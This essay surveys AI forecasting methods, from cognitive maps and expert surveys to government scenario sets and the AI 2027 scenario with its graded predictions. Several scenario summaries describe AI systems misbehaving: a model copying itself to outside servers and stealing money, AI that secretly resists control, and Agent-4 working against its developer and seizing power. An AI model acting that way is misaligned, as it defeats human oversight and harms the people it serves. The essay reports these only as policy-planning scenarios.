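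Bart Kosko's fuzzy cognitive maps, from the 1980s, replace the signs with numbers. Each node has a value between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. A computer then updates all the values in rounds. In a common form of the rule, the new value of node *i* is

*Aᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ* *Aⱼ*(*t*)), where *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The computer multiplies the value of each node that points to *i* by the weight of its arrow and adds the results. The function *f* then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

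An example map, with invented numbers, has three nodes: compute (the supply of computing power), algorithmic progress, and automated research, meaning AI that does AI research. Compute affects algorithmic progress with a weight of 0.4 and automated research with a weight of 0.5. Algorithmic progress affects automated research with a weight of 0.6, and automated research affects algorithmic progress with a weight of 0.7. Algorithmic progress starts at 0.5 and automated research at 0.1. The planners hold compute fixed, at 0.8 in one scenario and 0.2 in the other.

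With abundant compute, the first round gives algorithmic progress a value of *f*(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = *f*(0.39) = 0.60 and automated research a value of *f*(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = *f*(0.70) = 0.67. The second round repeats the calculation with these values.

| Scenario | Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant compute (0.8) | Algorithmic progress | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
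| Abundant compute (0.8) | Automated research | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Scarce compute (0.2) | Algorithmic progress | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Scarce compute (0.2) | Automated research | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The comparison between scenarios is the useful result. Abundant compute raises both other nodes, partly because they strengthen each other. The individual values mean much less. Automated research jumps from 0.10 to at least 0.60 in one round, mostly because *f*(0) is 0.5, which puts any node with positive inputs above 0.5. Further rounds barely change the values, and they settle at the same levels even if automated research starts at 0.9. The current state of the technology therefore has no lasting effect on the result, which is a serious flaw in a forecast. Values such as 0.68 also can't be read as probabilities, or rounds as years.

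### Judgmental distillation mapping

Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, proposed judgmental distillation mapping, a technique that would put dates and probabilities on such a map. Its inputs are historical data with statistical forecasts, expert forecasts, and scenarios from interviews, workshops or an earlier round of the process.

The forecasters divide this material into manageable pieces and prepare separate questions for each expert. They might show a robotics specialist a trend in research spending and ask whether it can continue and what could stop it. Over several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, they combine the answers into a single map of 6 to 30 technologies.

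Forecasters can estimate when the nearest of these technologies will arrive using existing methods, such as prediction markets or the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This gives each near-term technology a probability distribution over arrival dates. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws dates from these distributions and uses the experts' causal links to calculate when later technologies would follow. The result is a map with a range of likely dates for every technology.

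The links between capabilities on a map can matter as much as their expected dates. Suppose forecasters give AI a 50 percent chance of being able to run experiments by 2030, and the same chance of being able to keep track of months of work. Assuming the two are independent, automated research has a 25 percent chance of being possible by 2030 if it needs both, and a 75 percent chance if either is enough. If one breakthrough would deliver both, the chance is 50 percent. Experts who agree on when to expect each capability can therefore disagree widely about how likely automated research is by 2030.

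The technique is the centre of Gruetzemacher's "holistic framework". Its inputs come from surveys, interviews, indicators of progress and searches of publications and patents. To add the political, social and economic factors that a map of technologies leaves out, planners then write three or four contrasting scenarios for officials to read and a more detailed scenario network. They can also use a role-playing game. Forecasters use the map to decide which questions to ask next, and Gruetzemacher suggested repeating the whole process about once a year.

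Gruetzemacher acknowledged the method's weaknesses. It needs many experts, who may be hard to recruit or may all come from one organisation and share the same biases. It also needs a team of skilled forecasters, which is expensive, and the people who combine the answers have a lot of room to impose their own views. Nobody had yet shown that the method was accurate. Gruetzemacher proposed testing it on targets one to three years away, and accepted that if it did no better than existing methods, the case for using it would depend on its value for planning.

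### The expert survey and the thesis

One input was an existing expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Kang Bok Lee had carried it out at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed every question. The researchers avoided terms such as AGI and asked when AI would be able to do a given share of "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks that people do for pay. The survey included "narrow" scenarios, in which many specialised systems together reach this share, and "broad" scenarios, in which a single system does.

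The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The typical respondent gave an even chance that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028. Answers to a separate question implied slightly faster progress, with the median respondent saying that AI could already do 21.5 percent of tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40 percent by 2023 and 60 percent by 2028. These answers are hard to score even now, because nobody has a full list of paid tasks and people disagree about when automating one becomes feasible.

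Some of the respondents were poor forecasters. The survey included four short-range questions, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by a given year. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one of these a probability of 0 or 100 percent, a certainty that is almost never justified. People at the conference on human-level AI also expected every scenario sooner than the other respondents did, and with less uncertainty. All participants in the 2009 workshop came from that community, so a map with dates from the same group would probably have been too optimistic by the standards of the wider field.

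The answers about computing power show how easily experts can accept a trend without working out what it implies. The survey included a chart in which the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled every 3.5 months. The experts' combined forecast was a more than 75 percent chance that this trend would last another ten years. That would mean about 34 doublings, or roughly 20 billion times as much computation. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and the price of computation halved every year, a run that kept up with the trend would cost about $20 trillion in 2028.

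Gruetzemacher put the programme into practice in his doctoral thesis at Auburn, completed in 2020 and also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*. It demonstrated two new mapping methods alongside the survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi study, and produced forecasts with two of the techniques. Gruetzemacher knew of no earlier demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any field. The thesis showed that one researcher could carry out the steps, but nobody can test whether its forecasts are better than those of a simpler method until the forecast dates have passed.

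### The maps in 2026

Few people seem to have taken up the programme. A 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues concentrated on four ways to forecast AGI: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. It treated scenario planning as a complement to these. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a later project with a similar name, cited Gruetzemacher as a notable exception to the lack of thorough scenario modelling in the field, but it used a different technique, in which participants ranked separate elements of possible futures and a model then combined them. The project's author, commenting on *AI Alternative Futures*, called the survey "rather ambiguous" and described MTAIR, a larger effort to model the risks of transformative AI, as the more substantial project.

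Two likely reasons are the cost of the method and the better record of simpler ones. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note that a 1995 textbook extended a line through thirty years of computer chess ratings and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion in 1997. They also ran a Delphi study on how to forecast AI, in which 15 of the 32 specialists they invited took part. The group found statistical methods more promising, with expert judgment as a useful supplement. Parts of the mapping idea survive in conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, the equivalent of putting a number on a single arrow on the map.

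The 2009 map had more readers. The article by Adams and colleagues has about 150 citations in Scopus, although a citation does not mean that anyone used the map to plan research. The map's milestones remain a useful check because workshop participants wrote them down long before anyone could meet them.

AI has clearly passed the reading milestone. It has also met most of the story and scene comprehension milestone, since models can describe a film in words and generate video from a written story. Models can handle the academic part of school learning, but the full test also requires getting along with human classmates. General video-game learning is harder to judge. Models can work out simple games that are new to them, but the workshop's examples went up to three-dimensional shooters and flight simulators.

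Progress on the physical tests has been slower. Language models can answer one of the workshop's sample preschool questions, about where Sam will look for a ball that Ben moved while Sam was out of the room. But the preschool milestone also covers building with blocks and throwing balls, which are still hard for robots. Robots can do some chores in unfamiliar homes, but it is unclear whether any has met all the rules of the coffee test. No system has passed the Nilsson test, partly because so much paid work is manual.

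Adams and colleagues based their grid on the order of child development and thought that most ten-year-olds could make the coffee. AI systems learned to do university mathematics first, so their progress did not follow that order.

The 2009 map had no routes, so it could not show the one AI took, but the arguments at the workshop came close to describing it. The systems that led to today's AI were deep neural networks trained first on enormous amounts of text. The deep-learning researchers had the right technique, though they usually expected to begin with perception. It was the logic researchers who correctly wanted to begin with language, but their technique was wrong. The neural networks could skip much of the early development on the grid because people had already written down so much of what they knew.

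Other proposals from the 2010s were also partly right. Gruetzemacher and Paradice discuss a 2016 plan by Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues in which people would communicate with an intelligent machine mainly through natural language, as they now do. But the plan had the machine start from nothing and learn from a scripted teacher in a simulated "kindergarten". In a 2017 paper, Brenden Lake and others argued that human-like machines would need some of infants' understanding of objects and minds. Language models acquired at least some of this understanding from text, without anyone building it in.

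By 2019 the main parts of the eventual route were visible. Gruetzemacher and Paradice cited OpenAI's GPT-2, an early example of a modern language model, and the attention mechanism behind such models as evidence of rapid progress. Just over half of the survey's respondents thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the pace of AI research. An expert workshop that year would probably have put large language models and more computing power on its map, among dozens of other technologies. The experts would have found it much harder to foresee that these two would contribute so much to programming, mathematics and image understanding, which they might well have drawn as separate paths.

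## Sets of contrasting AI futures written for governments

Officials cannot test a policy against the thousands of paths on a technical map, so the organisations that advise them usually write a handful of contrasting futures. Some sets vary only one factor. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) varies the speed of AI progress, and finds it plausible that progress until 2030 will stall, slow, continue or accelerate. A ministry that also cares about jobs, security or relations with China needs scenarios that cover more uncertainties, and each one multiplies the number of possible futures.

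### Cutting millions of combinations to a handful

Many analysts handle this with morphological analysis, a larger version of the camera maker's table of combinations. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. That is too many to read, so analysts compare values two at a time and discard every combination containing a pair that could not occur together. Ten uncertainties form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, so analysts make 1,125 judgments. Each pair of values appears in 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, so ruling one out removes up to 4 percent of the total.

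The number of combinations that survive depends heavily on how strict the analysts are. If they reject one pair of values in ten, at random, about 85,000 combinations survive on average, and if they reject one in five, about 425 do. Even 425 futures are far too many to write up, so the analysts still have to group similar ones and choose among them.

Katzke compared several approaches to this problem in a 2024 article for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk. The easiest is to keep the set small. The economist Anton Korinek used a single uncertainty with three values: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic, an AI company, did the same for how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining the two uncertainties gives nine futures, few enough for a person to think through one by one. Katzke thinks this stops being practical at around four to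 six uncertainties.

Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had five uncertainties, which gave 486 combinations. To keep the work manageable, they examined each uncertainty separately, but this hid how the uncertainties interact. Katzke gives an example of such an interaction. AGI arriving in five years instead of twenty could be bad news if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is hard, and good news if it is easy.

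Kyle Kilian and colleagues had the largest number of combinations, 15,116,544. Their survey, *AI Alternative Futures*, covered 14 uncertainties, four with four possible values and ten with three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰). Experts rated how plausible each value was and how much it would help or harm security. The researchers then used computer-based morphological analysis to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters in the experts' answers, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

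Katzke objects that such scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. This is a serious problem, since Katzke recommends scenarios partly because experts and forecasters have a poor record on AI. In a 2019 tournament of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. The survey's values were also coarse. Its shortest timeline was "less than 20 years", so none of the 15 million combinations distinguished advanced AI arriving in two years from it arriving in nineteen.

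### The Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures. The Centre's online edition, *The future of AI*, organises them by whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress is gradual, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. These two questions allow only four combinations, but the analysts had started from a much longer list.

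Nine uncertainties, each with a yes-or-no answer, were chosen from an initial list of 25. The final list leaves out causes that were too remote, such as a global recession, and consequences of other items, such as job losses. One of the nine asks whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another asks whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

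Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations describes four groups of combinations that its analysts removed:

- Futures with neither automated research nor a reliable method of alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is weaker.
- Futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone while the leading American company is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless there is an international agreement.
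- Futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not lead to large-scale misuse.
- Futures with an intense race between the United States and China but no automated research.

These four rules on their own leave 210 combinations. The analysts reduced the remainder to about ten storylines by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see.

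The second rule removes a near-contradiction, but the third is an editorial choice. The analysts thought open models could plausibly exist without large-scale misuse, but left that combination out because misuse mattered more for policy. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers, repeats an older warning that scenarios are "always selective and political".

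The fourth rule is also doubtful. Two governments could race to use AI for hacking and drones long before AI triples the speed of research. Planners at the fictional camera maker made a similar mistake when they rejected a future that merely seemed unlikely.

The Centre then consulted 20 outside experts, excluding anyone with direct ties to industry. This kept out commercial interests, but also the people who knew most about unreleased models. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict. The analysts added a second ending after the experts described a long, tense balance of power. The analysts also considered giving each future a probability but decided against it.

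Each of the five scenarios has two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Larger models stop improving much, and companies turn to smaller, specialised ones | "A bright winter": investment collapses, but useful tools keep spreading | "Decentralised mayhem": hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful open model |
| Big AI | A few American companies sell AI agents that transform office work but still need supervision | "The agent economy": Europe develops a competitive alternative | "Silicon blackmail": the companies use Europe's dependence on them to resist its rules |
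| Diplomacy | A model called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating | "Licensed utopia": a treaty lets licensed companies develop AI under inspection | "Unstable pause": the United States and China begin to weaken their agreement |
| Arms race | Both countries start secret state projects, and China steals American models | "Hot war": China invades Taiwan | "Multipolar world": a nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce |
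| Take-off | AI takes over its own development and soon runs whole organisations | "The cognitive revolution": great wealth, with humans no longer fully in charge | "Loss of control": AI systems that only seemed aligned seize power |

The Centre also published growth rates for the computing power used in training, so readers can check its stories for consistency. For Take-off, it assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, starting from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would give about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or less with the gradual slowdown that the Centre also assumes. In the story, the figure passes 10²⁹ by the summer of 2028. The gap may arise partly because the story includes later rounds of training, but Schoemaker's ninth step should catch mismatches of this kind.

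Based on these scenarios, the Centre warns that AI may speed up its own development, that current oversight methods may fail as models improve, and that power may become concentrated among those who control chips, data centres and models. It also tells policymakers not to expect business as usual in any scenario, since even today's AI would change work if more people used it. It believes open models can limit the concentration of power, but only alongside much better defences against misuse.

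*AI Preparedness*, a follow-up report by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, offers twenty policies meant to work well in all five futures. It groups them under building Europe's capacity, defending its digital independence and leading on global rules, and assesses how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one is. This is more useful to an official than the stories alone, but a policy that works in all five futures could still fail in one the report leaves out.

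### The British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of work for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office, which advises the British government, consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. With two extreme outcomes for each, there were 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

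In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open models cause serious accidents and misuse. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies automate jobs with capable but narrow systems, which angers the public. In "AI 'Wild West'", authorities struggle with a large number of moderately capable systems, many of them built for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", society depends on a system too general for anyone to test fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors had hoped.

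By June 2026 the Government Office for Science had rewritten its whole set of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates job losses from AI use, making six uncertainties. It scores each from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most capable AI, the widest access, the best security, the most use, the most jobs lost or the most cooperation.

| Scenario | Britain and the world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Jobs lost | Cooperation |
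|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows after 2028, and AI adds little to growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, open models catch up, and attackers generally outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI replaces many office workers, and the profits mostly go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
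| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task and secretly resists control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Neither set includes any action by the British government, because departments are supposed to add their own policies and see what happens. The office also recommends testing how a plan would cope with a sudden shock, and backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

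Suppose a department plans to retrain displaced office workers as data analysts. In Slow Burn, the scheme is small and probably harmless. In Transformation Economy, it prepares people for work that AI can already do, while the new jobs need physical skill or personal contact. The department could make the scheme more robust by also offering courses in care and construction, and by deciding in advance what level of unemployment would trigger an expansion.

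The first set also produced a list of "low regret" policies: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely and working more closely with other countries. These are reasonable, but most officials would have supported them without five scenarios. Researchers showed the scenarios to members of the public, who put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The office says departments across government have used the scenarios and there is regular demand for them. It does not name a decision they changed, so their effect on policy is hard to judge.

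### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

Several of the Centre's assumptions already look wrong. In Plateau, a shortage of data and money nearly stops progress by late 2026. But outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the scenario, a European company also almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, which none did. AI could still reach a plateau, but later and with much more capable systems.

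The Big AI scenario depends on Chinese companies being more than a year behind by early 2027. The British office cites an estimate that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about three months. The strongest open models are Chinese, and they were still only months behind in late 2026. Export controls have not produced a gap of more than a year.

Take-off has been more accurate so far. In it, AI agents make a major leap in software engineering in early 2026, which is broadly what happened. But AI has also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in the scenario by mid-2026. Although AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, it is unclear whether research has sped up that much.

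The lower end of the British set from 2026 has a similar problem. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 can support scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own. AI passed that limit in mathematics within months of the set's publication. The office had already raised the lowest level once. A score of 1 described the modest improvements of "AI Disappoints" in the first set, but in the second it describes AI that writes nearly all code. A future that now counts as slow would have seemed fast in 2023, so scores from the two sets are not comparable.

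The scenarios at the fast end may also be too slow. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The British office reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a full working month, about 170 hours, in early 2027. In the two middle British scenarios, AI reaches that level in 2029 or 2030.

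This extrapolation covers software, where it is easy to check whether an answer is right. A system that fails half the time also cannot be trusted to do important work unsupervised. The office gives similar warnings. But its fastest scenario has AI surpassing experts in all areas only from 2029, and the Centre's has "superintelligent" agents on sale in early 2029. Neither set includes a future in which AI reaches that level in 2027 or 2028, although two of the Centre's advisers helped to write AI 2027, a scenario in which it does. A government that needs two years to pass a law should have at least one such scenario to plan for.

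### The society around the technology

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* that anyone studying the future of a technology should also study how the world around it could change. They imagine someone in the 1930s who knows that an atomic bomb is possible and wants to foresee its effects. This person could not have predicted from physics alone that the United States would use the bomb at the end of a world war, or that a long standoff with the Soviet Union would follow.

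They then suppose that scientists had made the discoveries sooner and several countries had built bombs in the early 1930s. Germany and Japan might have used them to threaten their neighbours, or fear of the bomb might have prevented a large war. The technology is the same, but it arrives during an economic depression, when extremist movements are growing and the League of Nations cannot stop aggression.

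Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for its context, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each possible context. In their example, software that finds links between distant fields of research could be valuable in a university that already encourages departments to work together, but would achieve little in one that keeps them apart.

The British and European sets only partly meet this objection. They include trade wars, elections and a possible conflict over Taiwan, but most of the changes in society come from AI itself. The Centre considered a global recession as a separate uncertainty but left it out of its nine. A pandemic or debt crisis unrelated to AI could matter just as much to a government trying to regulate it.

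The atomic example also shows a problem with the proposed remedy. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, so the war affected when the technology arrived as well as how countries used it. Planners therefore can't combine every AI scenario with every context. Four of each would give 16 combinations, and some would make no sense, such as record spending on data centres during a deep financial crisis. Planners would need another consistency check, which would require judgment.

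### Measuring what a set covers

A small set of scenarios can include every pair of answers even when it cannot include every combination. Three yes-or-no uncertainties have eight combinations of answers, but four scenarios cover every pair: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. Six well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair for up to ten yes-or-no uncertainties. Software testers use the same principle to find faults that appear only when two settings interact.

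The same measure applies to the British set from 2026. If scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, its six uncertainties form 15 pairs, each with four combinations of high and low, or 60 in total. The five scenarios contain 34 of these. Some of the other 26 may be implausible, but they include high capability with low adoption, which the office lists as a real possibility and which the first set covered in "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The new set's only scenario with very high capability also has the worst security, so officials could easily assume that the two always go together.

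*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a computer program to generate the whole set of scenarios. The user describes the starting situation, the actors and their goals, and the events that could happen, with the conditions for each. The user also sets the maximum number of events in a scenario. The program returns one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach within that limit.

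It also checks consistency throughout a story, whereas morphological analysis usually checks only the end state. In an example based on Shell's oil scenarios, a group of producers can impose an embargo only while they act together, so the program rejects any story in which the embargo continues after the group splits.

The researchers tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. Limited to five events, the program found eight outcomes, and across those outcomes five pairs were at war. These five included all three pairs that went to war by the start of 2026. A random choice of five pairs would include all three only about 2 percent of the time.

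Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though, because anyone who follows the news can name the countries most likely to fight. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars had begun, even though the starting data came from 2021. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

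The program can guarantee complete coverage only of the events its user has described. Abdelwahed and colleagues have not tried it on AI, which would require someone to first list what could happen and what would make each event possible. A list from 2023 could easily have left out a Chinese company training a competitive model at a fraction of the usual cost, as DeepSeek did little more than a year later.

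## The AI 2027 scenario and its record

The scenario sets for governments describe several futures in a few pages each, while *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. The story begins with unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, in December 2027. It splits into two endings in October 2027.

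The team said its goal was predictive accuracy, so the scenario is also a forecast. Schoemaker's method calls for several contrasting futures, but the two endings of AI 2027 share the same first two and a half years, so an official testing a plan for 2026 would have only one version of that year to test it against.

### The 2021 predecessor

Kokotajlo had published an earlier year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", on the internet forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He correctly predicted that models would improve by reasoning in written steps, that companies would gain from letting models compute for longer before answering, that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that a single training run would cost $100 million.

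Other predictions were wrong. He expected AI propaganda to do more damage than it has. One of the co-authors has since acknowledged this, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. He also expected AI to take until 2025 to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but a Meta system was already playing at a strong human level in 2022.

Kokotajlo's team chose which successes to list and admits that the story "got many things wrong", so the list does not give a success rate. Still, the predictions were specific and public, and few people were making them in 2021. Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 more speculative than the 2021 story, which followed fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities. AI 2027 follows such growth for about two years and then has AI take over AI research.

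### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and started over. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-playing game, informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

Writing in steps keeps authors from bending events towards a conclusion they already have in mind. It also tends to leave out surprises, because at each step authors naturally choose whatever seems most likely to happen next. If each of ten periods has a one in five chance of a major surprise, a reader should expect two, but a story built from the likeliest steps has none.

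The team finished the "race" ending first, then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches from the same point in the scenario, October 2027. AI 2027 recommends neither as a plan.

The date in the title was always earlier than the team's average forecast. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of very rapid AI progress was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' estimates were later still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four fifths of the futures the team thought possible.

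### The plot

The last column shows how fast the leading company improves its algorithms with AI's help, compared with its speed without AI. A value of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but often bungle simple errands | |
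| Late 2025 | OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds record-breaking data centres and develops Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 takes over much routine coding | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research into one national effort led by a fictional company, DeepCent | |
| Late 2026 | A cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil | 1.9 |
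| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps the more capable Agent-2 for its own research | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", better, faster and cheaper than the best human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful | 10 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public | |
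| August 2027 | The American and Chinese governments prepare for an AI arms race | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and the safety team finds signs that it is working against the company | 50 |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 | |

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a safer superintelligence. Humans survive, but a small group of officials and executives holds enormous power.

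### The models behind the dates

Most of the scenario's dates come from two models. The timelines model estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the takeoff model estimates how quickly AI will advance after that.

The timelines model extends METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. That length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. In early 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. Six more doublings, at four months each, would bring the length to 16 hours by March 2027. In the scenario, AI by then completes tasks that would take a skilled person years, so the doublings have to get faster.

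In the accelerating version of the model, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for an infinite number of doublings is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The task length therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this feature of the model and showed that a graph the team had shared did not match the model's equations.

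In response to the criticism, the team changed the model in July 2025, which pushed its median back by about a year and a half, and corrected the graph in December. The mistake in the graph also affected later judgments of the scenario. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation that Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that by early 2026 task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve but only 0.66 times that of the original.

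An accelerating trend is still possible. Someone who can manage a five-year project needs few new skills to manage a ten-year one, so each doubling may be easier than the last. But the measurements so far fit several curves, and small differences between them lead to very different dates.

The takeoff model starts with an estimate of how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from better AI. It then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. A supporter of the argument, replying to a critic on the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that people might need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do all AI research. In the scenario this step takes five months, which requires AI to make the work about twelve times faster on average.

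A shortage of computing power for experiments limits the speed-up. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so when algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast, total progress is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast.

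By September, algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast. OpenBrain already had more coding labour than it could use, so most of the gain since March has to come from better "research taste", meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running. If good judgment can't make up for scarce computing power, the takeoff would probably be much slower, even if the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's date.

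### The record so far

The outcomes in the table come mainly from gradings that the AI Futures Project published in February and August 2026.

| Date in the story | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | The best score was 74.5% |
| June 2025 | An AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this value in October 2025 |
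| Late 2025 | The leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI's was about $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | They were about 7 months behind |
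| Mid-2026 | The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | Probably not, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was secure against AI agents |
| End of 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | Probably reached at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up |

The project combines its numerical predictions by estimating how fast the world is moving compared with the story. For example, a company reached a value of $500 billion six months after publication instead of the predicted two, about a third of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the story's. Weighting its 15 predictions equally would have given 75 percent, but the project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it considered less informative.

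In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may be because it had stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow.

The project also judged that most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on schedule. Some were easy to get right, and the project admits that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already accurate when it was published. The section on coding automation in early 2026 was a better test, and it held up well.

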